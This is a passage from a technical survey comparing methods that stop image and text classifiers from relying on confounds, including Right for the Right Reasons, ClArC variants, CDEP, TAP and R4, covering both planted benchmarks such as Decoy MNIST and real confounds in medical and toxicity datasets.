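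The weights m determine which classes to correct. To correct all of them, Dreyer and colleagues set each weight randomly to 1 or −1 for every image. If all the weights were 1, a cast that raised one class's score by 3 and lowered another's by 3 would receive no penalty. With random signs, the average penalty is the sum of the squared effects, which is 18 here.

An example with two activations shows what each method does. The first, a₁, measures the real feature and is 1 for "yes" images and −1 for "no" images. The second, a₂, is 1 if the image has a colour cast and 0 if not. The later layers compute the logit a₁ + 3a₂, with the same weights as the confounded model in the RRR example. The cast's direction is v = (0, 1).

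A "no" image with a cast has activations (−1, 1) and a logit of 2, so the network wrongly answers "yes". P-ClArC moves it to (−1, 0), where the logit is −1 and the network correctly answers "no". A-ClArC moves a "no" image without a cast from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), which raises its cross-entropy from 0.31 to 2.13, so further training reduces the weight on the cast. For RR-ClArC, the gradient is (1, 3) and its component along v is 3, so the penalty is 3² = 9 before multiplying by λ. The penalty is zero only when the network gives the cast no weight.

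Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC by changing pixels directly. For each of the ten MNIST digits, they trained a network with 20% of that digit's images coloured. When every test image had the colour, accuracy fell to about 10% in the worst cases. After further training with the colour on 20% of the images in every class, all the networks did nearly as well on the coloured test images as on ordinary ones, about 99%.

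Their tests on activations are less conclusive because they simulated the confound by adding the same vector they had used for the correction. Good results show that the network ignores this vector, but the vector may not fully match the confound. In photographs of ocarinas, for instance, attribution maps suggested that the vector had missed part of a coloured pattern.

Dreyer and colleagues tested on images that contained the confound. On the brightened X-rays where RRR had failed, RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%, close to the 78.8% on normal X-rays. But RR-ClArC still penalises a local gradient, so like RRR, it could miss a confound whose effect has levelled off.

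### How projection can harm useful features

P-ClArC assumes that every useful feature is perpendicular to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. To see what happens when it fails, suppose someone labels 32 images for the colour cast, which appears in 11 of the 16 "yes" images and 5 of the 16 "no" images. The average activations are (0.375, 1) with the cast and (−0.375, 0) without it. The difference is (0.75, 1), which scales to v = (0.6, 0.8). Mixing the two classes put part of the real feature into v. Using only the "yes" images would have given the correct vector, (0, 1).

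The table shows the logits after P-ClArC with each vector. A positive logit means "yes".

| Activations | Right answer | No correction | P-ClArC, v = (0, 1) | P-ClArC, v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 4 | 1 | −0.9 |
| (−1, 0) | no | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1) | no | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |

All four answers are right with the correct vector but wrong with the mixed vector, including three that the uncorrected network got right. A real layer has many more dimensions, so removing one often does less damage.

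RR-ClArC would also go wrong with the mixed vector. If the later layers have weights w₁ and w₂, the penalty becomes (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)². The weights (4, −3) make this penalty zero, but the network still responds to the cast, only in the opposite direction.

How much P-ClArC damages accuracy varies widely between trained networks. Dreyer and colleagues hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some skin photographs, a change people can hardly see. Correcting for this confound with P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy on clean photographs from 76.2% to 75.1%, but reduced EfficientNet-B0's from 84.2% to 19.7%.

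Even an accurate vector can do harm, because a confound for one class may be valid evidence for another. In photographs where a planted timestamp correlated with the class "tench" (a fish), P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". RR-ClArC avoided this when Dreyer and colleagues set m to correct only "tench". Bareeva and colleagues introduced Reactive ClArC in 2024 to limit this harm. It suppresses the direction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class.

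Delzer and Bender's 2026 experiments suggest that separating a confound from valid features is especially difficult with little data. Their rarest groups had only eight training images each. P-ClArC raised average accuracy over the four groups from 51.1% to 78.6% when the confound was background brightness, but only from 72.7% to 74.4% when the task was to recognise blond hair and the confound was gender. Delzer and Bender suggest that so few images can produce a vector that is misaligned or entangled with valid features, though they did not measure the entanglement directly.

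The choice of layer matters too. Removing brightness worked best right after the first convolution, but the best layer for removing gender differed between two versions of the same dataset. One possible remedy is concept whitening, which Gupta and Narayanan describe as removing correlations from the latent space and aligning each concept with its own direction.

### Feedback as rules and prototypes

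Some networks represent concepts explicitly, so a person can correct them without finding a direction first. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) uses a network with two modules. The first turns an image into a set of objects with attributes such as shape, size and colour, and the second predicts the class from that set. Integrated gradients show which attributes mattered to the prediction.

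The person can respond with a rule, for example that colour should not count for a certain class. The rule masks the colour attribute in every image of that class, so nobody has to mark pixels. In computer-generated scenes, these explanations revealed confounds that image heatmaps could not identify, and training on the feedback made the network rely less on those confounds. But the first module needs concept labels, which record the attributes of each object in its training images. A rule also cannot cover a confound that is missing from the list of attributes, such as an unfamiliar stain.

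Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with typical parts learned from the training images. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, asked people which prototypes to keep and which to forget, then trained the network further on their answers. In an online experiment, feedback from people without special training helped the network learn prototypes free of the confound. The method needs only a judgement on each prototype, and it can deal with a watermark whose position varies between images. It seems less suited to a colour cast, which would affect every prototype.

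### SpRAy and the supply of group labels

The ClArC methods need group labels for a representative sample of images. A group label takes less work than a mask, but someone still has to know what the confound is and check each image for it. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the aeroplane padding, can do part of this work:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class.
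2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Use these links to give each map a few coordinates, so that similar maps lie close together.
4. Divide the maps into clusters.
5. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide which ones reflect a confound. Every image in such a cluster gets the corresponding group label.

The attribution maps can come from a deeper layer instead of the pixels, which helps when the confound and the object overlap in the image.

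Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to large datasets by scoring how clearly the clusters in each class separate, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first. On the coloured digits, six of the ten classes scored high, but the digit 8 scored close to zero even though its colour misled the network. A clear cluster may also be harmless. In photographs of swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters showed valid examples, and only the third showed a confound, bare male torsos.

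Delzer and Bender tested the labels on several confounds, mostly using 1,000 images, with as few as 10 in the rarest group. The table shows the share of correct labels in the groups where SpRAy did worst and best. For watermark strength and tissue staining, it covers the one version of the dataset that gave labels for both classes.

| Confound | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness, first version | 81.8% | 100% |
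| Background brightness, second version | 98.4% | 100% |
| Tissue staining | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Follicle size | 63.4% | 96.5% |
| Watermark strength | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| Gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |

For brightness, the first version had only three errors in 1,000 images. For watermark strength, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. When the confound was gender, the clusters often followed the background colour of the photographs instead. In one version of the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar across them instead of finding the difference in staining.

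Even these results took considerable manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many settings. They also knew which confound they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

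## Do these methods work on text and language models?

Labelling images for a confound takes work because a stain or a tint looks different in each one. In text, the confound may be a particular word, and a program can find every example that contains it, so the masks take little effort to make. This doesn't help with a confound such as writing style.

### From pixels to words

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't change slightly, so there is no derivative with respect to the word itself. However, a network's first layer replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers called its embedding, and these can change by small amounts. Attribution methods take the gradient with respect to each of these numbers, then combine the results into one score for the token. The simplest version multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

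$$
a_t = \sum_d e_{td}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{td}}
$$

Here e_td is the d-th number in the embedding of token t, and f is the network's output. If the embedding is (1, −2) and the gradients are (3, 1), the token's score is 3 − 2 = 1. If the gradients are (2, 1), the score is 0, but a penalty on the squared gradients would be 5. The sum suits text because a writer can include or omit a word but can't change only part of its embedding.

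The mask needs only one entry per token. Annotators can mark the words in each example separately, or they can write one list of words and let a program mark them in every example. But a list also marks words in sentences where they are a valid reason for the label.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used such a list to correct a classifier of toxic comments. They trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. According to attribution scores, most of the 91.5% came from the word "gay".

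Their explanation loss sums the squared attributions over the listed identity terms and does not constrain other words. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, using 50 points per comment. After training with this loss, the two probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%.

A larger test used template sentences, some harmless and some toxic, and filled each one with different identity terms. Each gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the error rate for each term and the overall error rate, so a gap of zero means that the classifier has the same error rate for every term.

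| Training | AUC | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing the terms closes the gaps by design, but it lowered the F1 score on ordinary comments from 0.728 to 0.607, while the penalty raised it to 0.752. This supports Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez's argument for penalising marked inputs instead of deleting them. When the penalty was applied to a classifier that was already trained, two further passes through the data almost closed both gaps, though the F1 score fell slightly, to 0.720.

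However, the template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also disregards identity terms used as insults. The penalty also raised training time from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with 10 points per comment instead of 50.

They also tried the reverse, rewarding attribution on a list of toxic words. This clearly improved accuracy when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data, but the benefit faded as the data grew. With the least data, flagging every comment that contained a listed word worked better than either network.

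### Planted words in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on text by planting confounds in sentences from film reviews, which an LSTM classified as positive or negative. In one version, they inserted "text" at a random place in each positive sentence and "video" in each negative one. In the other versions, the label could be predicted from which of two common words a sentence contained. In each version, they set the target importance of the confounding words to zero and tested the LSTM on sentences where those words no longer predicted the label.

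| Planted words | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" and "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" and "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The pronouns appeared in only about 2% of the training sentences, so the last row covers only test sentences that contain them. Although rare, this confound considerably hurt performance on those sentences. The gains are large, but as with Decoy MNIST, the researchers planted the confounds themselves. They also compared CDEP only with uncorrected training, so the results don't show whether it works better on text than a gradient penalty.

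### Does matching human rationales help on new data?

Annotators can instead mark the words that justify each label. These words are often called a rationale, and marking them is the text equivalent of marking the object in an image.

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a network to rely on rationales improves its performance on data from a different source. They fine-tuned a pretrained text network on short film reviews, then tested it on reviews from the same collection and from three unseen collections. They did the same for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They combined three attribution methods with six explanation losses. The table shows accuracy for reviews and F1 scores for inference with one of these losses, the average absolute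 difference between attributions and rationales.

| Attributions from | Short film reviews (seen) | Products | Restaurants | Long film reviews | Inference (seen) | Inference (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
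| A learned extractor | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

None of the 18 combinations significantly improved results on the seen datasets, but many did on unseen ones. The size of the gains is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, and on long film reviews the uncorrected network had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The learned extractor, a model trained to pick out important words, generally did worst. Joshi and colleagues suggest this is because they trained it to agree with people but not to be faithful to the network.

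Their other tests gave mixed results. One test used small edits that change a text's meaning, such as turning "big dog" into "small dog", and measured how often the network got the original and every edited version right. With input times gradient and the loss in the table, this share rose from 73.9% to 81.5% for film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% for inference. Another test used artificial sentences to check specific abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors. Most losses based on input times gradient reduced failures on this test, while the learned extractor increased them.

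A general list of sentiment words worked about as well as separate rationales on the unseen reviews. With input times gradient, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with rationales. But on the artificial sentences, only one of the combinations using a word list beat uncorrected training on average. The researchers suspect that a fixed list can limit a network's performance on harder examples, where the relevant words depend on context.

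*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) studied a known confound, that inference models can often guess the answer from the hypothesis without using the premise. The method acts on the attention weights in the last layer of BERT, a pretrained text network. These weights set how much each token contributes to the summary that the classifier uses. If people explained a contradiction by pointing to "dog", "swims" and "sleeping", the target gives each of these words a third of the attention. The loss is the squared difference between the model's attention weights and this target.

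With this loss on all 12 of the layer's attention heads, the share of attention on the premise and the marker after it rose from 23% to 51%. Accuracy was highest with only three heads supervised, but the gains were small:

| Test data | No explanation loss | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Text from other genres (MNLI) | 72.3% | 73.2% |
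| Sentences built to defeat simple rules (HANS) | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Deliberately difficult examples (ANLI) | 31.8% | 31.4% |

These figures average 25 runs, so most of the gains are probably real, though the gain on HANS was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words, accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected network, so the improvement, unlike HINT's, depended on which words people had marked. But accuracy on HANS stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and with a stronger network, DeBERTa, the gain on the original dataset shrank to 0.1 points.

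### Giving the model explanations to read

Explanations written in words could also serve as extra input to a model. Hase and Bansal (2021) argued in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that this was their most promising use. Their model retrieves explanations of training examples and takes them as input along with the new example. In their terms, RRR instead uses explanations as a prior, which makes training more likely to produce some models than others.

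One experiment tested the idea on artificial lists of 20 numbers. The label depended on whether one number appeared more often than another, and a code in the list determined which two to compare. Adding explanations that gave the meaning of the code raised accuracy from about 62% to over 98%, while training on ten times as much data without explanations reached only 87%.

However, the method failed against a confound. When a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the correct pair during training, accuracy was only about 75% on test lists where the pairs could disagree. Explanations that named only the correct pair didn't help. Both pairs fit the training labels equally well, and this method has no explanation loss to favour the correct one.

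Hase and Bansal also found no improvement on three real datasets, including e-SNLI, the source of the explanations that Stacey and colleagues used to supervise attention.

### Checking whether a classifier relies on a confound

A word can predict the label in the training data without the network using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for reliance directly, without attribution maps:

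1. A large language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
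4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly and consistently, the classifier relied on the pattern.

BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that predicted labels in a standard inference dataset. RoBERTa, a similar network with better pretraining, relied on six. Neither network relied on one of the patterns, even though it multiplied the odds of a label by ten. A list of suspicious words drawn from the data alone would therefore include some that need no correction.

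An audit found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label, but an edit can change other properties of the text. It can also remove several patterns at once, which exaggerates the effect of each.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as group labels instead of masks. On a collection of online comments with a confound like the one Liu and Avci studied, they retrained BERT's last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% reported earlier for groups labelled by hand.

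### Large language models

Classifiers such as BERT are far smaller than current large language models, which write text instead of choosing a label. These larger models can also pick up a confound from the examples in a prompt, without further training. If all the examples that mention cities have a negative label, the model may label the next text about a city as negative. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, reviewed many such cases and concluded that the larger models of the time were often more susceptible. An explanation loss can't act at this stage, because processing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

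Confounds that enter during training are a more natural target, but recent methods address them without word-level masks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) splits a prediction into two steps to reduce biases from pretraining. With only 100 training examples, its models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed standard fine-tuning and some larger models on two reasoning benchmarks. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to remove a false association while keeping the underlying concepts, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. An earlier approach, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes the directions of unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training, much as P-ClArC does for images.

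Applying RRR directly to a model that writes text would be difficult, partly because the output is long. A classifier needs one attribution map per example, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction needs its own map. A 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would require 500,000 scores for the prompt alone. Adding up the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer would give a single map, but a word that made one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely could then get a score of zero.

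Second derivatives are a further obstacle because computing them takes extra memory, which already limits the fine-tuning of large models. CDEP avoids them, but it requires a rule for splitting each type of layer.

It is also less clear what to mark. Suppose someone asks a model for a reference letter for Maria. The name should affect the greeting and the pronouns but not the amount of praise, so a mask would have to specify which words in the prompt may influence which words in the answer. Other confounds have no words to mark. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and many of the patterns they found concerned length and formatting. They didn't test whether any model relied on these patterns, but a word-level mask could not correct a model that did.

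## Which method removes confounds best?

No method is best in every study. When the confound is a small planted square and the network is small, RRR and counterexamples can make the network about as accurate as it would be without the confound. RRR is much less reliable in deep networks, and the gains are smaller and harder to measure for confounds that nobody planted. A new method also tends to beat its rivals in the paper that introduces it, so the best place to start is a comparison from a paper that doesn't propose a new method.

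### Six methods on planted squares

Friedrich and colleagues compared RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP, HINT and CAIPI's counterexamples on Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion-MNIST and the ISIC skin photographs. One of the four researchers, Kersting, had helped develop three of these methods. For the two decoy datasets, they trained a small convolutional network for 50 passes through the data, with a correct mask for every training image. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

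| Training | Digits, test | Clothes, test | Clothes, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confound in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | 98.7% |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 99.5% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 98.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 99.1% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 96.6% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 90.2% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 89.8% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 99.0% |

The methods perform almost equally well on images of digits, but they differ more on images of clothing. On the clothing images, RRR fully restored the accuracy lost to the confound, and counterexamples and RBR came within two points of full recovery. Training with counterexamples took little more than a third as long as training with RRR.

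RRR-G and CDEP did worse, apparently because their penalties suppressed some of the evidence about the clothes along with the squares. For RRR-G, this is consistent with the coarseness of Grad-CAM maps. The networks probably did not keep using the squares. A network that relies on the squares does very well on the training images and badly on the test images, as the uncorrected one did, with a gap of 41 points. The gap was 12 points for RRR-G and 13 for CDEP, close to the 10 points without any confound, so these networks had mostly lost accuracy on both sets of images.

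HINT's gap was still 41 points, so it did not remove the confound. Friedrich and colleagues used a simplified HINT, which compares the Grad-CAM map with the mask by squared difference instead of by rank order. Tuning may also partly explain the failure, since HINT gained 21 points on the same clothing images when the masks covered only half of the relevant region.

There are reasons to doubt CDEP's figures too. The search for λ covered values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and selected the highest for both datasets, so a higher value might have worked better. CDEP's gain on the digits was also almost as large when the masks marked an arbitrary region, so the masks can't explain all of it. The figures do replicate, since Rieger and colleagues had measured 97.2% for CDEP on Decoy MNIST and 99.0% for RRR, both within 0.2 points of the later results.

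In practice, people usually discover a confound after they have trained a network. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks without correction for 50 passes, until they relied heavily on the squares, and then switched the correction on. Every method except CDEP and RBR recovered its test accuracy. With RRR, the explanation loss rose sharply at the switch and accuracy dropped sharply before recovering. The researchers attribute this to insufficient tuning, which they suspect also caused RBR's failure. So RBR, which had the best score on the digits when applied from the start, may be a poor choice for repairing an existing network.

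### Planted tags in deeper networks

RRR works well on small images but not on large ones. Zhang and colleagues compared it with RBR and their own activation penalty, TAP, on 5,232 chest X-rays of children and 8,260 knee X-rays. They added the text tags described earlier and supplied exact masks for them. For the test below, they swapped the two chest tags and shuffled the five knee tags. The chest figures are F-scores (higher is better) and the knee figures are average errors in grades (lower is better), all averaged over five runs.

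| X-rays and network | Trained without tags | No correction | RRR | RBR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, DenseNet-121 | 0.943 | 0.426 | 0.429 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| Chest, ResNet-18 | 0.919 | 0.711 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Chest, VGG-16 | 0.913 | 0.717 | 0.928 | 0.825 | 0.922 |
| Knee, DenseNet-121 | 0.600 | 1.650 | 1.233 | 1.322 | 0.623 |
| Knee, ResNet-18 | 0.602 | 1.641 | 1.224 | 1.304 | 0.607 |
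| Knee, VGG-16 | 0.490 | 1.587 | 1.167 | 1.422 | 0.587 |

On the chest X-rays, RRR and RBR each worked well with two of the three networks and failed to remove the confound with the third. On the knee X-rays, both failed with all three. When Zhang and colleagues tested the RRR networks on knee X-rays without tags, the average error was about 1.24 grades, roughly what a network would get by giving every knee the same grade. RRR had reduced the networks' use of the tags, but the networks had learned little about arthritis.

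TAP came close to the network trained without tags in every row except the last. It also did well when a bright stripe down the side of the image replaced the tags, although DenseNet-121's error on the knee images was 0.85 grades in that test, compared with 0.62 for clean training. RRR did slightly better than TAP in one of the six stripe tests, on chest X-rays with VGG-16.

The same researchers also tested the three penalties on Decoy MNIST, where the ranking was reversed. With the squares changed, accuracy was 98.7% for RRR, 98.2% for RBR and 97.9% for TAP. A good score on Decoy MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on medical images, even when their confound is also a small mark in a known place.

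TAP's advantage on the knee images is too large to be due to chance. But its developers ran the comparison, and the tags suit TAP, which relies on the confound staying in the same place as the image passes through the network.

### Coloured patches on skin photographs

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the coloured patches in the ISIC photographs, using 21,654 images, of which 2,282 showed malignant lesions. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and picking out those whose colour was far from that of light skin. The researchers then trained only the last layers of a VGG-16 network, gave both classes equal total weight in the loss, and averaged the results over three runs.

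| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, and the standard deviations were small, below 0.006 for AUC. But its gain over no correction was only 0.02, and leaving out the patched images, which requires no explanation loss, achieved half of that gain.

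The training conditions are a more likely cause of RRR's poor result than the one Rieger and colleagues propose, which is that penalising gradients hinders learning of relevant features. Memory limits held RRR to batches of 16 images and ruled out a wide search for settings. Its training also broke down unless they cut the learning rate to 0.00001, a thousandth of the rate they used otherwise. The RRR network scored far below the uncorrected one on the full test set, where using the patches helps, so it had probably learned less about everything.

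Friedrich and colleagues found no gain from any method on the ISIC 2019 data. They tested on two sets of images with the same malignant lesions. None of the benign images had a patch in the first set, and all of them did in the second.

| Training | Accuracy, benign images without patches | Accuracy, benign images with patches |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 93.0% |
| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% |
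| RRR-G | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| HINT | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 92.6% |

A network that treats a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign should do better on the second set, and every network did. The difference was 4.6 points without correction. RRR-G narrowed it only slightly, to 3.9, and RRR widened it to 6.1. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the corrected networks still used the patches to some extent, although the attribution on the patches had fallen. Patched lesions may also be easier to recognise as benign for other reasons, which could explain part of the difference.

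The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Rieger and colleagues found only a small gain for CDEP, and the studies used different measures. AUC depends only on how a network ranks the images, while accuracy depends on the threshold it uses to separate benign from malignant. Accuracy also changes little when a network improves on a rare class. If the patch-free test images had the same proportions as Rieger and colleagues' data, a network could score about 81% by calling every lesion benign, and a modest improvement in finding cancers would barely raise the score.

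AUC on patch-free images can show whether a network has learned more about lesions, but not whether it has stopped using patches. Suppose a network treats the absence of a patch as a warning sign and raises its risk estimate by the same amount for every patch-free image. The AUC on those images stays the same because their ranking does not change, even though many more healthy people would get a false alarm.

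Differences in training may also matter. Most of Friedrich and colleagues' networks classified 100% of their training images correctly, which suggests that they had memorised many of them. A network that has memorised an image can classify it without using the patch or learning anything general about lesions. Friedrich and colleagues' RRR networks also used VGG-16 and batches of 16 images but didn't collapse as Rieger and colleagues' did, so small batches alone can't explain that collapse.

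Both groups also found other confounds in the photographs. Rieger and colleagues found a ruler in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Doctors often add one for scale when they suspect cancer, and both the corrected and the uncorrected network had learned to use it. Friedrich and colleagues noticed attribution on dark image corners after RRR had reduced it on the patches. If a network replaces one confound with another that is also in the test images, its test accuracy may not change.

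### Source tags and diseased leaves

Shao and colleagues tested RBR on two other confounds that were already in the data. In PASCAL VOC 2007, they used only the photographs of horses and dogs, where the confound was the source tags. They also used the leaf images in which Schramowski and colleagues' network had relied on the nutrient gel to recognise disease. In both cases they fine-tuned VGG-16 with RRR and with RBR.

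Every test image contained the confound, so the researchers replaced part of each image with random values. Replacing the marked region should barely lower the accuracy of a network that ignores it. Replacing everything else leaves only the confound, so a well-corrected network's accuracy should fall to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

| Training | Photographs, tag area replaced | Photographs, only tag area left | Leaves, background replaced | Leaves, only background left |
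|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71% | 74% | 50% | 70% |
| RRR | 81% | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| RBR | 84% | 76% | 62% | 51% |

On the leaf images, RBR did better than RRR. It reduced accuracy on the background alone to chance and raised accuracy on the leaf alone, though only to 62%.

On the photographs, RRR removed the confound better than RBR did. Shao and colleagues count the photographs as a success for RBR because it had the highest accuracy with the tag area replaced. RBR did make the network better at using the animals, but it didn't make it any worse at using the tags. The RBR network could still classify 76% of the images from the tag area alone, slightly more than the uncorrected network. RRR reduced that figure to 65%.

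Random values are unlike anything in the training data, so some of the lost accuracy in both results may come from the noise itself, especially on the leaves, where the background is a large part of the image.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A newer method tackles the main weakness of RRR, which is that it limits the gradient only at the training images themselves. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient found anywhere near the image:

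$$
\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \big\lVert\, m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\rVert_2
$$

Here m is the mask, and ξ is a change of size at most ε to the marked values. If the gradient with respect to the marked values is at most δ everywhere within this range, a change of size ε to those values can move the output by at most δε. The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons".

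The steep step on which RRR failed has a gradient of almost zero at both training values, 0 and 1, but a gradient of 100 halfway between them, at 0.5. If ε is at least 0.5, the maximum is taken over a range that includes this midpoint, so the penalty becomes large.

Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a real network, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change by following gradients. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 computes bounds through the network layer by layer, much as IBP-Ex does, and penalises an upper bound on the gradient. This bound may be far above the true value.

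The comparison below covers the skin photographs and the leaves. The average weights each group of test images equally. The combination of IBP-Ex with RRR comes from a 2023 study by Heo and colleagues, which two of the three researchers had worked on.

| Training | Skin, average | Skin, worst group | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.0% | 51.7% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
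| RRR | 72.5% | 63.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 83.3% | 70.9% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3% | 78.2% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7% | 66.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 82.3% |

RRR's results on the skin images help explain why the earlier studies disagreed. RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10, so whether it appears to help depends on the measure. Ghitu and colleagues found that their RRR network had become insensitive to the whole image, not only to the patches, which would account for the lower average. A simple change to RRR, averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of each image, raised average accuracy to 86.2% and left worst-group accuracy about the same, at 64.6%.

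A version of R4 did best on each dataset, but the best version varied. Rand-R4 led on the skin dataset, but on the leaf dataset its average was lower than the uncorrected network's, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points. Cert-R4 led on the leaf dataset and on Decoy MNIST, where its worst-group accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for RRR. On film reviews with a planted confound, the uncorrected network's worst-group accuracy was close to zero; RRR raised it to 64.7% and Adv-R4 to 83.0%. There are no Cert-R4 results for this text task or for the larger photographs of Salient ImageNet. On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 kept ordinary accuracy at the uncorrected level of 99.1%, while RRR lowered it to 95.5%.

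The attribution losses did less well in the 2026 tests by Dembinsky and colleagues, which used images of clothes on photographic backgrounds. Their average gain was at most 1.6 points, while the sufficiency objective from VisFIS gained up to 4.8. The researchers varied the share of training images in which the confound matched the class from 50% to 95%, and almost all the clear gains came at the high end. With no confound in the training data, none of the objectives made a noteworthy difference. A pretrained vision transformer showed the same pattern, though it was more accurate to begin with, which left less to correct.

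These gains are much smaller than the 31 points that RRR achieved on Decoy Fashion-MNIST. One likely reason is that the square there matched the class in every training image, so using it never conflicted with the labels. With a 95% match, one image in twenty contradicts the confound. The masks also differed. Friedrich and colleagues marked the square itself, while Dembinsky and colleagues marked the object and penalised attribution everywhere else, which spread the penalty over a large, mostly harmless area.

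### Choosing the penalty strength

Most of these figures depend on a value of λ that someone with a real confounded dataset could not have chosen. Validation data can be misleading when they share the confound. In Zhang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, with the tags as they were in training, DenseNet-121's F-score was 0.994 without correction, 0.994 with RRR, 0.952 with RBR and 0.941 with TAP, so someone relying on the ordinary validation score would have had no reason to correct the network. With the tags swapped, TAP was best and the uncorrected network worst.

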